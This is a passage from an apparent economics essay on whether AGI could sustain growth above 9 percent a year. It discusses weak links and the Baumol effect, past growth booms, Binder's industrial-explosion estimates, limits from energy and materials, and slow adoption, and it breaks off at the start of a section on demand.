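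These calculations assume that no one changes jobs. If people originally did all the work and machines took over half of it, the displaced workers could help with the other half. With σ at 0.5, output would then double again, to four times its starting level, and growth could stay at 9 percent for about 21 years. In the example of cognitive work, moving every office worker into the remaining jobs would double the labor there and raise output by 48 percent instead of 19, even without extra equipment.

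But many accountants could not become electricians or nurses, and retraining the rest would take years. The estimate that assumes nobody changes occupation is therefore closer to what would happen soon after a sudden breakthrough, and the larger estimate is closer to what would happen over decades.

### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. The Baumol effect is the resulting shift of spending toward whatever improves slowly.

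Slow tasks lower growth because total growth is an average of each task's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose half of an economy expands by 30 percent a year and the other half doesn't expand at all. If the elasticity of substitution between the halves (σ) is 0.5, total output grows by 13 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the fifth and 2 percent in the tenth. By then the fast half is still expanding by 30 percent a year, but people spend very little on it.

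Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that American farms became about ten times as productive between 1950 and 2021, while private business as a whole became a little over twice as productive. Food consumption did not rise tenfold, and farming now accounts for only about 1 percent of American GDP.

Computing is the more relevant case for AI. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of private business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose only from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3 percent. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

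A product's share of GDP does not always shrink as the product gets cheaper. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, gives the example of oil, which people first burned in lamps. Oil production grew a thousandfold, but its share of GDP rose because people found new uses for it in cars, aircraft and plastics. AI is probably more versatile than oil. Computers are also extremely versatile, but their share has fallen since 2000, as farming's did.

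### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth and then simulated its future. They used official data on output, labor and capital for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture over nearly the same period, and for four industries, including computers and motor vehicles, from 1987 to 2017.

No official data show what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. The estimated share for private business rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

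In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker. The switch saves nothing at first, but gains follow because the machine keeps improving while people barely get better at the same task. In private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

If machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the Baumol effect would have made them less and less important. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) would not have happened.

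Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and their estimates depend heavily on it. If machines took over tasks at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in the results.

The simulations of the future include a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, machines everywhere continue to improve as they have in private business, while in the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In the main path of each, the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

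| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | approaches 19% a year | infinite before 2060 |

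In the private business simulation, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. It makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always have to do 3 percent of tasks.

The number Φ measures how strongly the loop feeds on itself. When it is below 1, growth per person in the long run is

g = Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

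where n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 percent. A Φ of 0.8 gives 4 percent, 0.9 gives 9 percent and 0.95 gives 19 percent. Above 1, growth explodes. The private business economy would thus pass 9 percent eventually, but the acceleration is so slow that it has little bearing on this century. A small error in Φ would also put the long-run rate well below 9 percent or remove the limit altogether.

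Growth explodes under either set of assumptions if machines eventually do every task. If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

In the computer simulation, growth reaches 9 percent within about twenty years even though people still do some tasks. This result is more favorable to the case for fast growth than the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, suggests. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate, and assumes that tractors, cranes and hospital equipment start improving as quickly as computers have. Jones and Tonetti regard this scenario as an extreme.

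### Slow steps in research

Research has weak links too. Designing a cancer drug involves finding a harmful mutation, working out how the resulting protein behaves, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, sped up part of this work, but the compounds still have to be tested.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The benefit of slightly better AI depends on the share of the budget that goes to machines. If they account for 20 percent of spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up research by about 2 percent. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, and so does the benefit of each further improvement.

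Letting AI take over more tasks helps more than making it better at the same ones. If σ is 0.5, a laboratory where perfect AI does half the tasks for free makes progress four times as fast as one where people do everything, because the laboratory with AI can spend its whole budget on the other half. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, progress is 100 times as fast.

Jones assumes the laboratory can hire as many people as it can afford at current wages. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but wages would rise if all laboratories tried to hire at once. Money also cannot shorten every step, since a trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years whatever its budget.

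Software development has fewer slow steps. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can repeat almost every stage of it thousands of times on a computer, whereas new drugs and chips need physical tests.

### Whether AGI leaves any weak links

Cunningham replies that AGI can by definition do everything people can, so an economy held back by tasks that still need people does not yet have AGI. On this view, models like Jones and Tonetti's predict modest growth only because full automation takes decades in them. Cunningham asks why economists are so confident that it will take that long.

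In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones finds it "distinctly possible" that growth would accelerate if machines could do every human task. The large gains come only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so the disagreement is mostly about how long that would take.

The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. Cunningham's definition includes physical jobs. AGI that did only cognitive work would leave those jobs to people, as in the example where output rises by 19 percent, or by 48 percent if all the office workers change jobs.

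Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. Coey was responding to the January draft, in which output in 2040 was only 4 percent higher than it would have been without acceleration. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at the same rate, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and its parameters come from decades when AI could do very little.

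The point about directed research is good, because removing a weak link is profitable just when everything else has become cheap. Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. This would change less than it seems to, since Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace people at any task the machines can do cheaply enough. The outcome depends on how soon machines become good enough at the remaining tasks. Machines might also help people do the slow tasks faster without replacing them, which the model does not allow.

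Jones's own forecasts have since become less cautious. In a later version of the fastest simulation, discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. They also think most of the remaining weak links will be something other than human labor.

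AI might also come very close to full automation without reaching it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky expects a dramatic acceleration if AI can do everything that scientific progress requires, but he calls this condition the weakest part of the argument because AI might do only 99 percent of what is needed.

The last few percent of tasks are decisive for a singularity but matter much less for 9 percent growth. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people must always do 5 percent of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class. If everyone stays in their old jobs, making the other 95 percent free raises output 3.6-fold. But if labor earns 65 percent of income at the start and every worker moves into the remaining tasks, 13 times as many people do them and output rises about 47-fold, equivalent to 45 years of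 growth at 9 percent.

If a small set of tasks always required people, growth could not accelerate forever, but it could still exceed 9 percent a year for decades. That would require machines to take over the other tasks quickly and most people to be able to do the ones that remained.

### Demand for human-made services

Some work might stay human even if machines could do it equally well, because customers want a person to do it. A robot couldn't replace the musicians at a concert, for example, if the audience wanted to hear people play.

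Restrepo classes much of this work, such as crafts, live performance and judging, as accessory, so it would not hold back growth as long as its price stayed within bounds. Restrepo also doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. People might choose a human therapist over an equally good machine, but perhaps not over one that has the skills of all the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour.

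Whether human-made services are accessory in this sense depends on people's tastes. Trammell shows that even a mild preference for them could be enough to make them dominate spending. In the essay's example, a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made services. Human services provide at most 1 of the 11 possible units of satisfaction, and people can live well without them. But people eventually get tired of more machine-made goods, while human services remain scarce.

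Suppose each person has one unit of human services. With two units of machine-made goods per person, people spend 12 percent of their money on human services. With five units they spend 52 percent, and with ten they spend 99 percent. If machine-made goods increased by 30 percent a year throughout, total growth would fall from about 26 percent to 14 percent and then to less than 1 percent.

A strong enough preference for human services could keep measured growth below 9 percent even with full automation. Cunningham objects that this preference affects workers' share of total income but has little bearing on production, since the output of everything else would still be doubling every year. That is true of the quantities, but real GDP gives little weight to goods on which people spend little.

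Trammell thinks this is unlikely because inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and tents, and would spend all their extra money on singers. People today still spend only a tiny share of their money on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

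Customers' loyalty to a familiar product has usually done little to protect its sales from new products. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than 50 percent in 1940 to less than 20 percent today, as other companies introduced more varieties. Human services also take up customers' time. As machine-made entertainment gets better, people give up more by spending an evening watching a mediocre human performer, and some would not go even if the ticket were free.

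The evidence on what richer people buy is mixed. Trammell cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. But labor's share of national income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because technology created new uses for capital. In an exchange with Imas, Trammell argued that the spending of today's billionaires is a poor guide to the future, just as studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would not have shown how an American on $40,000 a year spends money now. Imas agreed that AI would do more than make a fixed set of goods cheaper.

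Trammell concludes that a preference for human-made goods will slow the decline in labor's share of income but probably not reverse it. Growth could still be slow, because spending could move to other things that stay scarce. If people spent most of their money on natural beaches and historical artifacts, workers would earn a small share of income, and growth would be slow because nobody can make more of them. If people instead spent it on weapons, marketing or lawsuits, where each side tries to outdo the other, machines could keep supplying more and measured growth could stay high.

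## How fast factories, power and robots can multiply

Even if machines could do every job, they would first have to be built, along with the factories and power stations that support them. Past booms give some idea of how fast an economy can do this.

### Economies that have grown faster than 9 percent

| Economy | Years | Average growth per year | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–1973 | 9.2% | copied technology, high investment |
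| South Korea | 1963–1991 | about 10% | copied technology, high investment, exports |
| China | 1980–2011 | about 10% | copied technology, high investment, workers leaving farms |
| United States | 1941–1943 | about 18% | idle workers, war orders |
| Guyana | 2020–2024 | 40% | offshore oil |
| Ireland | 2015 | 26% | relocated company assets |

Japan's output quadrupled between 1955 and 1970, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan*. Japanese companies could buy steelmaking and electronics technology that American firms had already developed, and the country invested a large share of its income in using it. As Japan caught up, growth fell to 4 percent a year between 1973 and 1990, and it has averaged less than 1 percent since. South Korea and China each followed a similar path for about three decades. A farm worker who moved to a factory produced several times as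 much, often with machines designed abroad.

The United States is the only one of the six that was already at the frontier. Its real GDP rose by about 64 percent from 1940 to 1943. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and almost none were by 1944. Factories added night shifts, car makers switched to aircraft, and the government bought the output. Growth slowed to 8 percent in 1944, and the economy shrank over the next two years as war orders ended. The figures are rough because a tank has no market price and the government controlled many other prices.

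According to the World Bank, Guyana's output grew more than fivefold between 2019 and 2024, including a 63 percent rise in 2022. Growth then dropped to an estimated 15 percent in 2025. The country has about 800,000 people, and foreign companies supplied the equipment to pump its oil. The IMF (2025) reports that oil output rose by nearly 58 percent in 2024 and the rest of the economy by more than 13 percent, helped by heavy public spending on infrastructure.

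Ireland's statistics office first estimated 2015 GDP growth at 7.8 percent, then revised it to 26.3 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Handful of multinationals behind 26.3% growth in GDP*. A few multinationals had moved patents, aircraft-leasing assets and legal headquarters to Ireland. Khder and colleagues, writing for the French statistics institute, found no similar increase in jobs or physical capital. An Irish official quoted in AJOT's *Ireland's economy grows 26% as U.S. companies chase lower taxes* called the jump a "level shift". Accounting rules did allow the increase to be counted, however. OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) points out that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the same assets and used them in production.

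None of this could lift world growth in the same way, because moving a patent to Ireland adds nothing to world output and the world has no richer economy to copy. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy notes that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause any of the earlier accelerations, including those of the Asian tigers. He still gives another episode of double-digit growth some chance, because such episodes have happened before.

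The American war economy is the closest precedent for growth under AGI. It shows that a frontier economy with plenty of spare labor can reorganize its factories and grow at double-digit rates for a few years. AGI could provide spare labor without a depression first, and keep providing more. The wartime boom ran out of workers, so it is weak evidence of how long growth could last if factories could make workers too.

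### Measuring how fast industry can copy itself

If robots and factories can build more robots and factories, output grows in proportion to capital (Y = aK). The growth rate then depends on how long the whole stock of equipment takes to double, and doubling every eight years means growth of about 9 percent a year.

Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output about every year without any new production technology. The calculation, set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

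Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry uses up 50 cents of materials and services for each dollar of yearly output. It also needs 75 cents' worth of buildings and machines, which lose 8 percent of their value a year. Replacing that loss costs 6 cents, which leaves 44 cents for expansion. If the industry reinvests all of it, its stock of buildings and machines grows by 44/75, or about 59 percent, a year.

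The calculation covers 400 industries and solves for the mix of products that lets them all expand together as fast as possible. In that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction makes up 20 percent, compared with 5 percent today. Robots and data centers together make up only about 2 percent.

Binder then adds the complications one at a time. In the table, each row includes those above it.

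| What the estimate includes | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, everything reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

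Even the slowest of these results implies growth of 26 percent a year. Tables for other industrial countries give similar rates, mostly with doubling times of one to two years. Ireland's table gave a doubling time of about seven months, but Binder excluded it because multinationals' profits inflate the country's measured output relative to the factories there.

In Binder's model, the cost of replacing workers has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four people, and that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data center, replaces about 130. If both costs were ten times higher, the day-and-night economy would take 1.5 years to double instead of 0.9. The server figure relies on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.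 In a LessWrong discussion of the analysis, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could seriously slow growth, but he didn't expect them to stay that high for long.

The calculation also requires AGI to do physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because people have operated mechanical arms from a distance since the 1940s and have even used them for surgery. This is good evidence that crude hardware can do skilled work under competent control, but weaker evidence that it would be fast enough for ordinary building sites, because people have mostly used remote control where nobody could be present.

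### A comparison with China

China's growth in the 2000s provides a rough check on these rates. China had a large supply of workers from the countryside, invested about 40 percent of its output and grew by about 10 percent a year. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, or grow by about 50 percent a year.

The gap exists mainly because the two economies invest in different things. If capital wears out at 5 percent a year, China's figures imply about 2.7 units of capital for each unit of yearly output. Binder's fast-growing economy needs only about one, because it builds machine tools and steelworks, while China also built apartments, railways and airports. Chinese workers also needed training and housing, and robots would need much less of either.

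An automated economy that invested the way China did would therefore grow at roughly 9 or 10 percent. For it to double every year or two, its owners would have to put most of its output into industries that make industrial equipment. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to push them to do this. That is possible, but input-output tables don't show what owners will choose. Grilo (2026) argues more broadly in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

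The comparison may even overstate how much growth automation would bring, since some of China's growth came from adopting better foreign technology. But AGI would probably invent better technology, and Binder's estimate leaves that out.

### The first few years

Annual doubling is the rate an economy could reach after rebuilding itself around heavy industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder estimates how long the rebuilding would take. A simple version starts with no automated industry at all. Each year, the existing economy puts a share f of its output into automated factories, which reinvest everything they produce. If their capital grows at a rate r and they need k units of capital per unit of output, their output matches that of the old economy after

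T = ln(1 + r × k/f) / r

years. With r = 0.6 and k = 3, a share of 13 percent gives a doubling after about 4.5 years. A share of only 0.1 percent gives 12.5 years. Cutting the initial investment by a factor of 130 costs just eight years, because nearly all the growth comes from the factories' own reinvestment.

By the same formula, if 13 percent is invested, total output grows by about 6 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 17 percent in the third. If only 0.1 percent is invested, growth takes about nine years to reach 9 percent. These results assume that the old economy keeps going as before. But 13 percent is roughly what American companies and households now spend on all physical capital, and much of that replaces worn-out equipment, so diverting it all would let existing factories and houses decay.

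Binder's more detailed model follows 71 industries and keeps consumption from falling. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest important industry to double because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. It takes about four years to double at today's operating hours and about two more to double again. If construction delays average a year and the economy invests at most 30 percent of its output, the first doubling takes almost seven years. That is growth of about 10 or 11 percent a year, which is still above 9 percent but much closer to it than the headline result.

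Binder uses electricity as a proxy for the size of the economy. He doesn't convert physical output into GDP because he argues that prices would change too much for the result to be meaningful. A rough conversion is still useful for the early years. Construction, machinery, metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics now make up about a tenth of American output. If they all doubled in one year and the rest of the economy didn't grow, total output would rise by about 10 percent. So the start of an industrial boom could push growth above 9 percent, long before the whole economy doubled every year. Later, machine-made goods might become so cheap that they counted for little in GDP, as with the Baumol effect.

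### Power, metals and land

Physical inputs can also be weak links if their supply can't grow quickly and nothing can replace them. An input that is merely expensive or slow to build is less of a problem, because the economy can devote more resources to it.

Electricity seems to belong to the second group. Under the day-and-night schedule, Binder's economy doubles in 0.9 years with today's energy sources, 1.4 years with nuclear power, and 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. More storage would lengthen the doubling time, but storage would have to become far more expensive to stretch the doubling time to eight years. China's electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, so a large economy can expand its power supply faster than 9 percent a year,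 at least by burning coal.

Oil has a firmer limit. Binder estimates that the world has already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that the rest could not support building an economy five times today's size. Even at 9 percent growth, the economy would reach that size in 19 years, so vehicles and machinery would need to run on electricity or synthetic fuel by around then. Coal is plentiful enough, but Binder warns that burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

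Metals are less of a constraint because they remain in use instead of being burned. Iron and aluminum ores are abundant. Copper is harder to obtain because the average ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, so miners have to dig up more rock for each ton. Binder estimates that mining a ton of copper would take about twice as much equipment in an economy five times as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. But metal mining is a small part of the economy, so these increases barely change the overall growth rate. Aluminum can also replace copper in most wiring and motors.

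A few rarer elements could matter more. Some of the strongest magnets need dysprosium, and getting enough of it could mean mining 50 to 100 times its mass in other, unwanted rare earths. Motors can use weaker magnets, but they then perform considerably worse.

Land would eventually run out too. The solar design in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* would deliver about 40 watts per square meter on average. At that rate, panels covering roughly 450,000 square kilometers, about the size of Sweden, would supply the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Covering all land would supply about 330 times as much. An economy could double its power use every year for only a little over eight years before reaching that limit, but it could increase its power use by 9 percent a year for 67 years.

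### Construction time and chip plants

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but Binder notes that most factories take one to two years. These delays matter more when growth is fast, because the materials in an unfinished factory could otherwise have gone into equipment already producing more equipment.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* includes a simple formula for this effect. Adding consumption and wear to it gives

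g = s × a × e^(−gL) − δ

Here s is the share of output reinvested, a is the amount of new equipment that one unit of equipment could build in a year, L is the delay in years and δ is depreciation. The table uses a = 0.9 and δ = 0.08, which come close to Binder's day-and-night economy, and converts the results to yearly growth.

| Average delay | Everything reinvested | Half reinvested | A quarter reinvested |
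|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127% | 45% | 16% |
| 2 years | 43% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 years | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 years | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Slow construction would keep growth below 9 percent only if consumption were also high or the economy needed much more capital. With three units of capital per unit of output, 5 percent depreciation and half of output reinvested, growth would be 12 percent without any delay and about 9 percent with a two-year delay. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually, so a five-year delay corresponds to projects that take ten years.

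The delays in Binder's third part are shorter than they would likely be in the first years of a boom. He assumes that AGI eliminates all time spent on permits and administration, and he leaves out waiting lists for products such as aircraft, turbines and transformers. Waiting lists don't limit the long-run growth rate, since suppliers can expand. But if everyone tried to build power stations at once, turbines would be scarcest just then.

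Chip plants may be the hardest thing to expand. One LessWrong reader thought doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is extremely complex and slow to add capacity. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy to hold it back, and that building more plants can make up for slow construction. That answer works if the problem is cost, but not if growth is limited by a few machines or skills that nobody can copy quickly. Binder acknowledged that the model might miss such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader suggested older kinds of chips would be much easier to produce in large numbers.

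This dispute matters more for whether the economy could double every year than for whether it could grow 9 percent a year. The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has recently been doubling about every ten months, far faster than 9 percent growth would require. A shortage of chips would keep growth below 9 percent only if replacing workers took far more computing than Binder assumes, or if the current expansion stopped.

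### Redesigning industry for speed

In the first two parts, Binder keeps the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive workers and slow growth. In the third, he considers what would change if owners redesigned production for cheap robots. They could do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs. They could also make equipment lighter and less durable, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Binder also draws on methods from 1947, when steelmaking and other heavy industries needed more workers but less machinery. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

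He is most confident about removing what only people need. He can't determine from national statistics how far builders could simplify equipment, because that is an engineering question. The estimates for substituting robots for other machinery come from small changes in wages, but he applies them to a fall in labor costs of more than 90 percent.

The fourth part considers energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. Today's solar panels take about a year. Binder designs a thin plastic solar film that lasts only one year, with iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometers long, and estimates a payback time of about ten days. The system could double in about 16 days, allowing for the factories that make it and the time they take to build.

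That result is an upper limit on speed for one industry. Making energy free in the ordinary model raises the maximum growth rate by only about 30 percent, because machine tools and steel then limit expansion. Several parts of the design also need more development. Nobody has deployed the required solar cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it must last a year.

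In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI says this energy study is the only public example it can think of that combines detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about advanced AI. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to build. One of its examples of such work succeeding is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, made 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and it expects such studies to be more reliable at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when it will be built.

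In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss even faster growth, with doubling times of about a week. They describe three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories make more robots and factories without human workers, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The first phase could raise output quickly by making existing workers more productive, but it would not by itself add to the workforce. Sustained growth would begin in the second phase.

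They also think the case for runaway self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, partly because automated factories can multiply even without new ideas.

People who argue that factories and robots could double in days or weeks often cite living things, such as algae, some of which double every few hours, and fruit flies, which double every few days. Epoch AI accepts that these prove physical things can multiply quickly but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. Binder adds that algae can't generate electricity or carry power over long distances. Ordinary factories are a more useful comparison for growth of 9 percent, since they could reproduce hundreds of times more slowly than fruit flies and still support that rate.

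## Adoption, investment and demand

Factories that can copy themselves raise growth only if firms build them, use them and find buyers for what they make. Moll and Imas expect these steps to be slow, which is one reason they consider 4 to 5 percent growth a more reasonable baseline than double digits for the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy.

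They show that a textbook Solow model with harmless-looking numbers produces a growth explosion once machines replace labor. They object that such models assume five conditions: fast automation throughout the economy, continued spending on what AI automates, buyers and investors for the output, no highly destructive cyberattacks, and automated research.

The five conditions for fast growth tend to hold or fail together, because AI that could automate the whole economy quickly could probably also do research and defend computer networks. If each condition had an 80 percent chance, all five would therefore be more likely to hold than if they were independent, when the chance would be about a third. Automated research may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's model and Binder's both produce very fast growth without any new technology. Adoption and demand are harder to do without, because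 every route to fast growth needs people to use the machines and a reason to build more of them. Spending could also shift to slow tasks, as with the Baumol effect, which would hold growth down.

### Why new technology takes decades to pay off

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly only then, rising by about 5 percent a year through the 1920s. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors and traced the delay to the design of factories.

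A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to tear it down, which delayed much of the change until owners built new factories.

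Offices can have the same problem. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI system that prepares an application in two minutes instead of two hours. If a committee still meets once a week to approve loans, customers hardly get their money any sooner. To gain more, the bank has to let the system approve ordinary loans itself. That means connecting the system to old databases, deciding who is responsible for a bad loan, and persuading the committee to give up its power. In the meantime the bank pays for both the old process and the new one, so its productivity may fall at first.

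Regulation can also limit the use of AI that works well. If only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, an AI that diagnoses better than any doctor still needs a doctor's signature, and a job that machines could do remains a weak link. Cunningham accepts that regulation keeps output below its potential, but argues that the rules would have to become far tighter to contain growth this fast. A rule that permanently cuts output by 30 percent, phased in over ten years, lowers annual growth by about 3.5 percentage points during those years and doesn't affect it afterwards. If potential output doubled every year, regulators who wanted to hold growth to 9 percent would have to forbid more than 95 percent of it within five years.

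Cunningham also expects the rewards for evading such rules to become enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. Cunningham's argument is convincing for rules that only a few countries adopt, but less so for rules that most rich countries share. Safety rules and permits slowed the construction of nuclear plants for decades in several rich countries, even though cheap electricity was valuable. But nuclear power never offered gains on the scale of AGI, so there was much less pressure to relax those rules.

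### Closing a gap that keeps growing

Cunningham's reply to slow adoption, in which actual output closes 3.5 percent of the gap to potential output each year, predates Moll and Imas's essay. If Y is actual output, P is what the economy could produce with full use of its technology, and k is the share of the gap that closes, then

Y(this year) = Y(last year) + k × [P(this year) − Y(last year)]

With k at 3.5 percent, the economy takes about 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Cunningham calls this a very conservative reading of research on how technologies spread. If potential output doubles every year, then after five years it is 32 times its starting level and actual output has almost tripled. The table applies the same formula to slower growth in potential output.

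| Yearly growth of potential output | Actual growth in year 5 | Actual growth in year 10 | First year above 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 98% | 2 |
| 50% | 17% | 42% | 4 |
| 20% | 4.5% | 11% | 9 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 28 |

In every row, actual output eventually grows as fast as potential output. When potential output doubles every year, actual output settles at about 7 percent of potential, or roughly four years behind.

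In the last row, growth is about 4 percent in year 10 and 6 percent in year 15, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The same slow adoption is therefore compatible with both their forecast and Cunningham's. Much of the apparent disagreement about adoption is about how fast AGI would raise potential output.

The formula assumes that an economy can absorb twice as much change in a year if the gap is twice as wide, which is optimistic because firms have a limited number of managers and building sites. A more cautious version measures the gap in doublings and closes 3.5 percent of it each year. If potential output is eight times actual output, the gap is three doublings, and actual output grows by about 7.5 percent that year. Under this version, growth passes 9 percent in year 4 instead of year 2 if potential output doubles every year, and in year 18 instead of year 9 if potential output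 grows by 20 percent a year. Year 18 is beyond Moll and Imas's horizon.

A bigger problem is that potential output depends on investment, and investment depends on sales. In the table's first row, the economy could produce about 1,000 times its original output after ten years but actually produces only 70 times that output. Investors with more than nine tenths of their machines idle would be unlikely to pay for another doubling of capacity. Better software could still raise potential output for a while, because it gets more work out of chips that firms already own.

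### What could speed up adoption

People had to work out how to use past technologies. AGI could do much of this work itself, including redesigning a firm and connecting its old systems to new ones. If it could use the same screens, forms and tools as an employee, a firm might not have to reorganize before using it.

Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers joining the economy. They are clearly right about today's AI, which still needs people to check its work and do the parts it can't. The comparison improves as AI approaches full AGI with capable robots, although a legal system that holds people responsible for mistakes would still treat AI and human workers differently. Greater intelligence also doesn't automatically bring trust. A hospital might want to watch an AI surgeon for a year before letting it operate alone, however good its results were in the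 first month.

Competition can spread a technology through an industry even when existing firms resist it. An accounting firm that uses AI to halve its prices takes customers from its rivals, so AI use in the industry grows even if those rivals never adopt it. New firms also have no old buildings or habits to replace. But public hospitals, schools and courts rarely lose customers to start-ups, so they could remain slow to adopt AI for much longer.

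Countries compete too, and the fastest-growing one can raise world growth a great deal even if it starts small. If a country with 1 percent of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, world growth would pass 9 percent in the fourth year. But that country would need huge imports of metal and equipment, so its trading partners could slow it down.

### Who would buy the output

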